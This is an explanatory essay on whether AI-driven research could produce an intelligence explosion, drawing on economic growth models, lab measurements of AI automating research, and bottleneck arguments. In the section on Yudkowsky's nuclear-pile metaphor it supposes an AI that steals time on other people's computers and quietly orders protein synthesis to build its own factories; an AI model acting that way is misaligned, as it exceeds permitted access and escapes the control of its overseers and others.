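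How well a larger number of people can make up for lower ability depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose that one mathematician has a 50% chance of solving a problem, and that everyone can recognise a correct solution. If other people each have a 1% chance, 69 of them working separately have about the same chance of solving it as she does. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, it takes nearly 700,000 people. If none of them is able to solve it, adding more people like them doesn't help. This fits the finding that the hardest Olympiad problems were the best guide to later success.

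A larger population also has smarter people at the top, but their ability rises slowly as the population grows. The smartest of a thousand randomly chosen people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the smartest of a million about 4.9. That thousandfold increase raises the highest IQ by about 25 points. Some of the discoveries that Kremer's model explains by population size may have come from these rarer people.

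Yudkowsky's main illustration is a chess game that Kasparov played online in 1999 against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and another master advised it. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into a game.

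Yudkowsky originally took Kasparov's win as evidence that thousands of human brains, linked only by speech and writing, could not match one exceptional brain. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's public forum during the game, so Kasparov could use the team's analysis as well as his own, while the team could not see his. Yudkowsky accepts that this weakens the evidence substantially. The team's advantage in numbers was also smaller than it looks, because most of the voters were too weak to add much to the analysis. The game is better evidence that groups outperform their individual members than that one genius outperforms a group.

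He sees the same pattern in science, where he thinks an extra decade is worth much more than extra researchers. The number of scientists grew enormously during the twentieth century, yet in his judgement the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admits that this is an outsider's impression. Later scientists may also have faced harder problems, in which case the slow progress is weak evidence of how well they worked together.

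Some obstacles that hold back groups of people would not apply to software. The World team couldn't copy Kasparov's skill, and no university knows how to train another von Neumann. But a company with an AI that was an outstanding researcher could run thousands of copies of it, each starting with everything the original had learned. Firms using Hanson's emulated workers would likewise have little reason to copy an average employee when they could copy the best one they had scanned. The number of workers and their average ability would then rise together, even if nobody designed a mind better than the best human one.

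## What happens in models where minds can improve themselves?

If a company makes a thousand copies of its best AI researcher, it has a thousand equally able researchers. With cognitive reinvestment, those researchers would also design a better successor, which would design a better one in turn. Several writers have tried to work out whether such a series of improvements would speed up or stall.

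### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

Yudkowsky uses k, a number from nuclear physics, as a metaphor for how much further improvement one improvement in a mind makes possible. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. In physics, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces in this way. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

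Suppose engineers improve an AI by one unit. If k is 0.5, the AI can use that improvement to gain another half unit, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units including the first. If k is 1, the AI gains one more unit in every round. If k is 2.3, roughly the value in a nuclear explosion, the tenth round alone adds more than 4,000 units.

The time between rounds matters as much as k. In Fermi's reactor, where the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, k was only 1.0006. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from fragments that broke down some time after the original atom split. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. For an AI, an improvement that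 requires a new chip factory is like a delayed neutron, while rewriting its own code or renting more computers would bring a prompt return.

Yudkowsky describes three cases:

- **k below 1, the "fizzle".** Companies can build an AI as able as John von Neumann, but it achieves less than he did because the easy discoveries have gone. Millions of such AIs achieve only slightly more than one, and people are cheaper to employ.
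- **k just above 1, the "combustion".** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI gradually raises the growth rate as it takes over more of the thinking. No single AI matters much beside an economy of more than seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, though he says Hanson has not confirmed it.
- **Prompt k far above 1, the "explosion".** An AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on other people's computers, and soon becomes able to design proteins. It emails its designs to laboratories that can deliver within days, and uses the results to build tiny factories and much faster processors.

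The argument for the middle case relies on a value of k taken from the economy, where nobody has ever reinvested in better brains, and on the assumption that the same value would apply to AI. A constant k above 1 produces exponential growth, with doublings at regular intervals. For growth to be faster than exponential, k must rise or the rounds must get shorter. The reactor metaphor is limited here because Fermi controlled k by moving a rod, whereas an AI might change its own k. Yudkowsky notes that an AI, unlike the reactor's uranium, could look for ways around an obstacle.

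### Speed and resistance

Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to the claim that k is 1 when improvements are measured in percentages. If people can design an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, that AI can design one 10% more intelligent again. The speed of growth also depends on how long each design takes, which the thesis does not cover. If every design takes a year, intelligence doubles about every seven years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If a designer who is 10% more intelligent also works 10% faster, the endless series of designs takes only 11 years in total. If the gain instead halves each time, to 5% and then 2.5%, the thesis is false and intelligence levels off about 21% above the human level.

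The philosopher Nick Bostrom put time into the calculation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides the effort going into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power, by the system's resistance to improvement, or recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works through the algebra. At first, the optimisation power comes from human engineers. Once the AI does nearly all the work on itself, optimisation power is proportional to its own intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, I then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and I rises by the same amount every year. If each unit becomes easier to add, so that recalcitrance is proportional to 1 ÷ I,

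dI/dt = c × I²

Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year. The solution is

I = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1 × t)

where t is the time in years. Intelligence doubles after 5 years, doubles again after another 2.5, and again after another 1.25. It would become infinite after ten years. With the same starting speed and constant recalcitrance, every doubling would take 6.9 years, and with recalcitrance rising in proportion to I, the doublings would take 10, 20 and 40 years.

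Recalcitrance would be falling if a fixed team could double a system's intelligence at regular intervals. The second doubling would add twice as many units of intelligence as the first for the same work, so each unit would take half as much. Bostrom gives Moore's Law as a possible example, but acknowledges that chip companies have put in more and more resources. Hoffman adds that in various industries with steadily falling costs, production has doubled in less time than it took costs to halve. This suggests that at least some of the apparent ease of progress came from growing effort.

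Hoffman also considers an AI that can divide its effort between rewriting its software and earning money to buy hardware. Suppose its intelligence is proportional to software^0.6 × hardware^0.6. If it only rewrites its software, its growth rate keeps falling, because the exponent on software is below 1. If it does both, the exponents add up to 1.2, so growth accelerates. It should spend half its effort on earning money, so its progress would depend partly on the rest of the economy, much as Hanson expects.

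Bostrom's equation does not distinguish between better minds and more minds. Optimisation power and intelligence have the same units, so a system with an intelligence of 2 contributes as much as two systems with an intelligence of 1. Economists have made the same simplification in most of their work on AI.

### When software has to improve faster than ideas run out

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied an economic growth model to AI research. They asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research needed to improve AI software while the number of computers stayed the same.

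If a company's computers can run 1,000 AI researchers, and those researchers make their own software twice as efficient, the same computers can run 2,000. But the easiest improvements are then gone, so the next doubling takes more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much new research as the last. Twice as many researchers can do this in the same time, so progress is steady. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates even without more computers or human researchers.

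This is the same kind of ratio as the 0.32 that economists found for the whole US economy. At 0.32, doubling research effort eventually makes technology only about 25% better, so an economy of copied researchers running on a fixed stock of computers would slow down. Software appears to give much higher returns. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, based on how fast several kinds of software improved and how fast research inputs grew.

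Other researchers have estimated r for particular kinds of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used computer chess in 2024, while Ho and Parker Whitfill used language models and computer vision in 2025. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also used evidence from computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects these estimates. The last column below is derived from r by assuming that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work.

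| Estimate | Software | r (range) | Time for each new doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | 1 to 4 | Between the same and 41% less |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 11% less |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 15% more |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 28% less |
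| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 13% less |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. A value above 1 does not necessarily mean a sudden explosion. If r is 1.2, ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, but the next doubling still takes almost a third as long as the first. If r is 4, it takes less than 1% as long. Software must have some limit, so Davidson and Houlden examine how far it could improve before reaching one.

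These models count AI as additional workers. Eth and Davidson include greater competence as well as lower cost in software progress, but the growth model converts everything into one quantity of research labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, to illustrate the problem. If research labour is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than he can. Quality of mind, the q used earlier, stays at 1 throughout. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise describes the feedback as producing "greater numbers and efficiency of AI systems".

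### How much does one better model help?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the value of a better mind by asking how much more research gets done when an AI becomes more capable. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no additional human researchers or computers. Unlike Good, they do not think this must happen once machines can design better machines.

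Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They then follow one extra point on the index through three steps:

1. The more capable AI increases the research effort going into better algorithms.
2. The extra research makes training more efficient. The algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs have also roughly tripled, so a 1% increase in effort eventually brings a 1% increase in efficiency.
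3. More efficient training produces a more capable AI. A threefold increase in efficiency adds about seven points to the index.

With these figures, a one-point gain leads to another if it raises research effort by about 15%. That is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, or a k of 1 in Yudkowsky's metaphor. For comparison, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

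The first step is the hardest to measure. In a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming assistant Claude Code and there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. Scores have risen by 16 points since then, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The researchers conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

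A gain of 9% per point gives a k of about 0.6. Feedback of this strength would still matter, because each point that came from human researchers or new computers would eventually lead to 2.5 points in total (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5).

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty about either figure. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would make each point worth only 2% to 4%. But if the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of them was worth 19%. The threshold could also be lower. It falls to about 8% if the second step uses Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, and present feedback would then already be just strong enough. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding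 what companies should measure than for judging whether an acceleration has begun.

Cunningham and colleagues account for the quality of AI researchers by multiplying the computing power used to run them by a factor that rises with capability. Rough estimates of this factor imply that making a model one point better adds as much research as running 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. A company would then reach the threshold when running AI researchers accounted for about half of its research spending if the figure is 35%, or nearly all of it if the figure is 16%.

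This is a partial measure of the returns to intelligence, but it depends on a fixed exchange rate between better models and more computing power, taken from two older studies of different tasks. Extra computing power can't always make up for a weaker model. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found the first improvements cheaply, but in one run they found hardly any more after spending a few thousand dollars. People continued to make progress, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If a better model could find improvements that the old one would never reach, treating it as equivalent to more computing power would understate its value.

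Cunningham and colleagues say that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood, but they point out that a forecaster can measure how much research speeds up with each new model without a theory of those returns. These measurements can usefully stand in for the missing evidence, at least for the next few models, though the speedup from each new model has already changed as AI improved.

They also warn that an acceleration could be narrow or brief. AI might become very good at making algorithms more efficient without becoming much better at other work. Or it might improve only part of the training process, and the rest would then slow progress.

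### Cheaper workers who can do more tasks

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* addresses the problem of the computer science students by dividing research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing power. Research can keep accelerating without more people or computers only if both improve fast enough.

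Suppose research consists of ten equally large, necessary tasks, and AI can do nine. People must still do the tenth, however efficient the AI becomes. If the whole human staff moves to that task, research can go at most ten times as fast as before. Now suppose AI learns the tenth task without becoming more efficient. The company has to spread the same computers over all ten tasks, so total AI labour does not grow.

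The paper estimates capability with METR's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the research that still requires people, but this estimate comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers it to about 30%. The condition for capability still holds at 30% if the other values stay the same.

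The condition for efficiency is much closer to failing. The amount of work that AI can do with a given amount of computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. If research inputs also include the computing power used for experiments, they grow faster and r falls to about 0.8. The 2.5-fold figure is based on four estimates, which range from about 9% growth a year to more than threefold.

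In simulations that varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time. The paper warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the result depends on which ranges the author chose. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations, so better data on the cost of running AI would help most.

This model again treats AI systems as workers rather than better minds. They learn to do more of the tasks that people can do, and their numbers grow as they become cheaper to run. The model treats doing a task better as doing it more cheaply. It therefore leaves out an AI with far better judgement than any human about which research to pursue, which is close to what Good had in mind. If such judgement has large returns, an explosion could happen even where the simulations show a slowdown.

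### What AI companies report

Companies have begun to publish data on how much of their own research AI does. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright (2026) divided the company's work on its models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had taken it over. They reported that Claude led, under human supervision, less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

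The change was very fast, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't check them because it published only the totals. The share of work that AI leads also differs from the pace of research. Suppose AI did its 26% instantly and at no cost, and the staff moved to the other 74%. If every task is necessary, research would go at most 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). If progress on some tasks can partly make up for slow progress on others, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes, the limit is a little over twice the old speed. AI could add to this by helping people with the remaining work. But the index measures how widely Anthropic uses Claude, and a company could hand over much of its research to AI that was no better than the staff it replaced.

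Estimates from employees have other problems. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether its earlier model Opus 4.6 could automate research. People can also be wrong about their own productivity. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved since then, but the trial is still a good reason to be cautious about the fourfold estimate.

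Even if the fourfold gain is real, estimates of its effect on progress differ. Anthropic said that doubling its pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40 times the original productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up the staff's work fivefold would be enough. If smaller gains follow the same pattern, staff working four times as fast would raise the pace of progress by about 30% on Anthropic's estimate and 80% on Redwood's. The disagreement is mainly about how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster but other inputs stay the same.

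Test scores show the results more directly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's analysis of its models' scores on the Epoch index. Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, scored about eight points more than Opus 4.6 had two months earlier, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic calculated that scores were rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The large difference shows how much the estimate depends on a single model. One unusually good model could produce the same jump without any lasting change in pace.

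The scores since then do not show a sustained doubling. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, reported in September 2026 that the best score in the industry had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to Anthropic's trend of 15 to 16 points a year before Mythos Preview. AI could still be contributing substantially to this steady growth, because progress might otherwise have slowed as improvements became harder to find. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

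One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring the quality of a mind by comparing Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. In chess, a player who scores 64% against an opponent is about 100 rating points stronger. The result suggests that Claude's judgement improved, but it does not show how much faster research goes with better choices.

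Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to run randomised trials of what each gain in capability adds to research. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, and compare their progress. It could also give a third group the older model with much more computing power, to test whether additional copies can do the work of a better mind.

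## Would the limits on human research also slow better minds?

An AI with better judgement than any human researcher would still face the problems that people have not yet solved, and it would still need equipment and time. The strongest case for relying on the history of economic growth is that it shows how hard new ideas are to find, even though it includes no redesigned minds. If that difficulty is the same whoever is looking, it will slow better minds too.

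### How fast are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of technology with the research effort behind it, both for the whole US economy and for individual products. They define

research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ number of researchers

If a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing by 2% a year forever, research productivity would be constant. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of a highly educated worker. If that pay is $100,000 a year, a laboratory that spends $10 million a year counts as 100 researchers, even if it spends some of the money on microscopes.

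The 2017 working-paper version by Bloom, Jones and colleagues reports that US research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while technology grew no faster at the end of that period than at the start. Research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while research effort on chips grew 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the industry's research productivity fell between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which spending they count. For Intel alone, they estimate a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

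Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips also improved far more. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues calculate β (beta), the annual fall in research productivity divided by the annual growth in technology. The working paper gives a β of 3.4 for the economy and 0.2 for chips. Keeping up the same growth rate therefore takes about ten times as much research (2 to the power 3.4) each time the economy's technology doubles, but only about 15% more each time chip density doubles.

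A 15% increase would hardly have affected Yudkowsky's Moore's Law calculation, in which the engineers run on the chips they design. The endless series of doublings would take about 42 months instead of 36. But the estimate for chips covers all research spending, including equipment, and faster thinking would not provide more equipment.

Research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, and in more than 85% of the companies that Bloom and colleagues examined, but it rose for cotton on one measure. In cancer research, the years of life saved per publication increased until the mid-1980s and then fell, so ideas can become easier to find for a while. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) warns that poor data and strong correlations between inputs and outputs can make such estimates unreliable.

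### Harder problems or inefficient science?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the decline would affect any researcher. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are warier and swim deeper. He calls this "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it. One of his examples is medicine. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. (Jack Scannell and colleagues, who compiled those figures, also blamed stricter regulation.)

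Thorstad accepts that AI would avoid one cause of the decline, the growing amount that researchers must learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors are getting their first patent at older ages and working in larger teams.

Yudkowsky thinks the main problem is that extra people add very little to human science. Scientists have to share ideas through speech and writing, spend years learning what others already know, and work in institutions that often fund the wrong projects. He quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new theory wins because its opponents die, which doesn't happen any sooner if there are more scientists. He also suspects that universities know how to produce people with doctorates but not good scientists. A single AI running on more computers might have none of these problems.

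He considers the possibility that problems are getting harder, but finds it hard to see how scientific fields could add people at just the right rate to keep progress steady. Nobody has to coordinate this. Suppose research effort grows by 4.3% a year and β is 3.4. If technology grows by 2% a year, research productivity falls by 6.8% a year. Effort grows more slowly than that, so progress slows. If technology grows by only 1%, research productivity falls by 3.4%, which is less than the growth in effort, so progress speeds up. In both cases, growth settles at about 1.3%, where productivity falls as fast as effort grows.

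This answers Yudkowsky's puzzle, but his explanation could still be correct. Growth data mainly determine the ratio λ ÷ (1 − φ), so we can't use them to tell whether extra researchers add little (a low λ) or ideas are getting much harder to find (a low φ). The table shows three possibilities that fit the US ratio of 0.32. As before, the last column assumes a fixed number of researchers whose minds improve in proportion to technology.

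| λ | Gain in discoveries from doubling the number of researchers | Returns to quality (σ) above which growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.3 |

The last row is close to Yudkowsky's view. If he is right, an intelligence explosion is compatible with the same history and would need only about a tenth of the returns to quality that the first row requires. Falling research productivity is therefore weaker evidence against an explosion than it first appears. But a λ of 0.1 is extreme, since it means a thousand times as many researchers would only double the pace of discovery. Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 1 and say that economists have not agreed on the right value.

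Another possible cause is that the average researcher has become less able. If the best candidates go into research first, a growing profession has to recruit people with less talent for it. Bloom and colleagues try to correct for this by giving less weight to researchers who earn less. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that falling average ability still explains a substantial part of the decline, which should therefore be partly temporary. If they are right, more able researchers would have made faster progress on the same problems.

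### Does difficulty depend on the mind?

Even if Thorstad is right that problems get harder for everybody, they may get harder faster for some researchers than for others. Suppose each new problem requires one more correct step than the last. One researcher has a 50% chance of getting each step right, and a better one has a 90% chance. The table shows how many attempts each needs on average if a single mistake means starting again.

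| Steps in the problem | Attempts at 50% per step | Attempts at 90% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.9 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 8.2 |

Both researchers would report that ideas are getting harder to find, but each extra step doubles the work for the weaker researcher and adds only 11% for the better one. A forecaster who had studied only the weaker researcher would greatly overestimate how much the rising difficulty would slow the better one.

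Some problems don't work like this. If nobody has any idea which of a million compounds will cure a disease, and the only way to find out is to test them, a better mind needs as many tests as anyone else. Most research probably lies somewhere between these cases.

Economists could test whether harder problems or institutions cause the decline by comparing a field whose funding suddenly doubled with a similar field whose funding didn't. If discoveries in the first field eventually almost doubled, λ would be close to 1 and harder problems would have to explain most of the decline. Economists could also study small teams, which have less trouble communicating. If teams of the same size make slower progress as their field gets older, large institutions can't be the only cause.

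Researchers could test this more directly by giving several AI models the same series of problems, in the order in which people solved them, and measuring how the cost of a solution rises. Thorstad's claim would be stronger if the cost rose at the same rate for weak and strong models. In the METR experiment on training a small language model, AI agents stopped finding improvements while people kept finding them at a steady cost. This suggests that the rate depends on who is doing the work, but the experiment covered only one task.

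### When thinking is not the slowest step

Research also needs telescopes, laboratories and computers. Yudkowsky accepts that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. Mathematicians need little more than time to think. He argues that most fields are closer to mathematics, since most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the main limit, researchers would run it around the clock, as astronomers do.

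That argument shows only what limits research now. If researchers became a hundred times faster, their equipment could become the main limit almost everywhere until somebody built faster equipment.

Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that an AI might escape the problem through biology. If it could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, he expected molecular nanotechnology to follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, but the nanotechnology has not followed. AlphaFold 2 also learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. This is evidence that solving one difficult intellectual problem need not remove the physical obstacles. However, Yudkowsky meant a superintelligence that would design the next steps itself, and AlphaFold only predicts structures.

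Economists describe the problem with a weak-link model, in which output depends mostly on the tasks that have improved least. Michael Kremer used the idea in another 1993 paper, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 2011 Charles Jones used it to help explain why some countries are so poor. A factory with good machines and skilled workers still produces little if the electricity keeps failing. Charles Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones later applied the same reasoning to AI and showed that growth can depend on essential tasks that are hard to improve, however good machines become at everything else.

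How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose research needs equal amounts of thinking, x, and experiments, y. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½ × x^(−3) + ½ × y^(−3))^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If thinking becomes ten times as fast and the number of experiments stays the same, output rises by only 26%. The next table compares this increase with the increases at other elasticities.

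| Elasticity of substitution | Output with twice as much thinking | Ten times as much | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | No limit |

At 0.25, the first doubling produces a 21% improvement, which is most of the gain possible without more experiments. Someone who measured only that doubling might not realise how little further improvement was left.

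But the calculation assumes that better thinkers need just as many experiments. Suppose a chemist takes one day to choose an experiment and nine days to run it, and succeeds on her fiftieth attempt. The work takes 500 days. If she could choose instantly, it would still take 450. If she thought at her normal speed but chose so well that she succeeded on her fifth attempt, it would take only 50. Better judgement can save laboratory time that faster thinking can't. This saving must have a limit, since even the best chemist has to learn some facts by observation, but a weak-link model based on human research can't show where that limit is.

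Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* what extra intelligence adds when other things are scarce, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force with no spare planes gains nothing from more pilots, and research may likewise run short of data or have to wait for cells to grow. Laws and people's habits can delay the use of a discovery, and some systems are too chaotic for anybody to predict. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles in time.

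Amodei, whose company sells AI, guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' progress in biology in five to ten years. That would make research about ten times as fast, a much larger gain than a weak-link model with a low elasticity allows, but far too slow for a takeoff within days. He is right to ask how much greater intelligence would help, since the returns will differ between fields and will change as other inputs become scarce.

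AI research has its own scarce inputs. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the feedback from better AI to faster research could weaken if companies ran short of computing power for experiments, or if AI could not do some parts of the work. A company might have a million AI researchers but enough chips to test only a thousand of their ideas. Past improvements in algorithms have depended on growing computing power, and shortages of electricity or money could slow that growth. More useful AI would earn companies more money to spend on chips, but chip factories take years to build.

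### Thorstad's doubts about rapid growth

Besides harder problems and bottlenecks, Thorstad points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the factories that make them cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect hardware to improve more slowly, but weaker reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion driven by better software on the same chips.

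He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

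But whether progress looks like a straight line can depend on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to outscore them by about 10 to 1, and a player rated 800 points above by about 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon could be one, although the resources companies put into AI have also grown exponentially.

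A straight line also doesn't rule out accelerating progress. On the index that Cunningham and colleagues use, each threefold increase in training efficiency adds the same number of points, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. Progress can still sustain itself if each point increases research effort enough.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis, which compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the beginning of a new field, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both objections are sound, and the example is very weak evidence that improvements would continue in proportion.

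However, progress could still go a very long way even if the thesis is slightly wrong. Suppose people design an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, and each later percentage gain is 5% smaller than the one before (10%, then 9.5%, then about 9%). Intelligence levels off at about seven times the human level. If each gain is only 1% smaller than the last, it levels off at about 17,000 times the human level. The outcome therefore depends on how fast returns diminish, and the growth record can't provide that rate for minds that design other minds.

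Thorstad thinks that anyone predicting such extraordinary growth has to provide equally extraordinary evidence, and that until they do, we should consider it unlikely. This is a fair demand of people who are confident of an explosion, but it is a weaker reason to be confident that there won't be one, because people have never tried to improve minds in this way and the usual slow growth in other technologies may not be the right comparison.

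### More code, but few extra releases

Software development is now a large-scale test of what happens when AI speeds up only part of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

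The tools included programs that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with similar developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
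| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model in which people must still review the code and prepare each release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, the same value as in the first row of the elasticity table. Across four app marketplaces, they found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months.

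This is good evidence that speeding up one task can have a much smaller effect on the final product, but the size of the effect is less certain. Developers chose whether to use AI, and although the researchers matched them carefully, those who did may have been about to start busier projects anyway. Releases also vary in quality, and the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

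We can learn much less from the study about redesigned minds. The AI tools changed how quickly developers could produce code, but the same people still checked it and decided what to publish. An AI that could do every stage would not have to wait for those people, though it might still have to wait for customers. Demirer and colleagues say that future gains will depend partly on whether AI learns to write code that needs less review. If it does, the human stages will take less time even if the reviewers work no faster.
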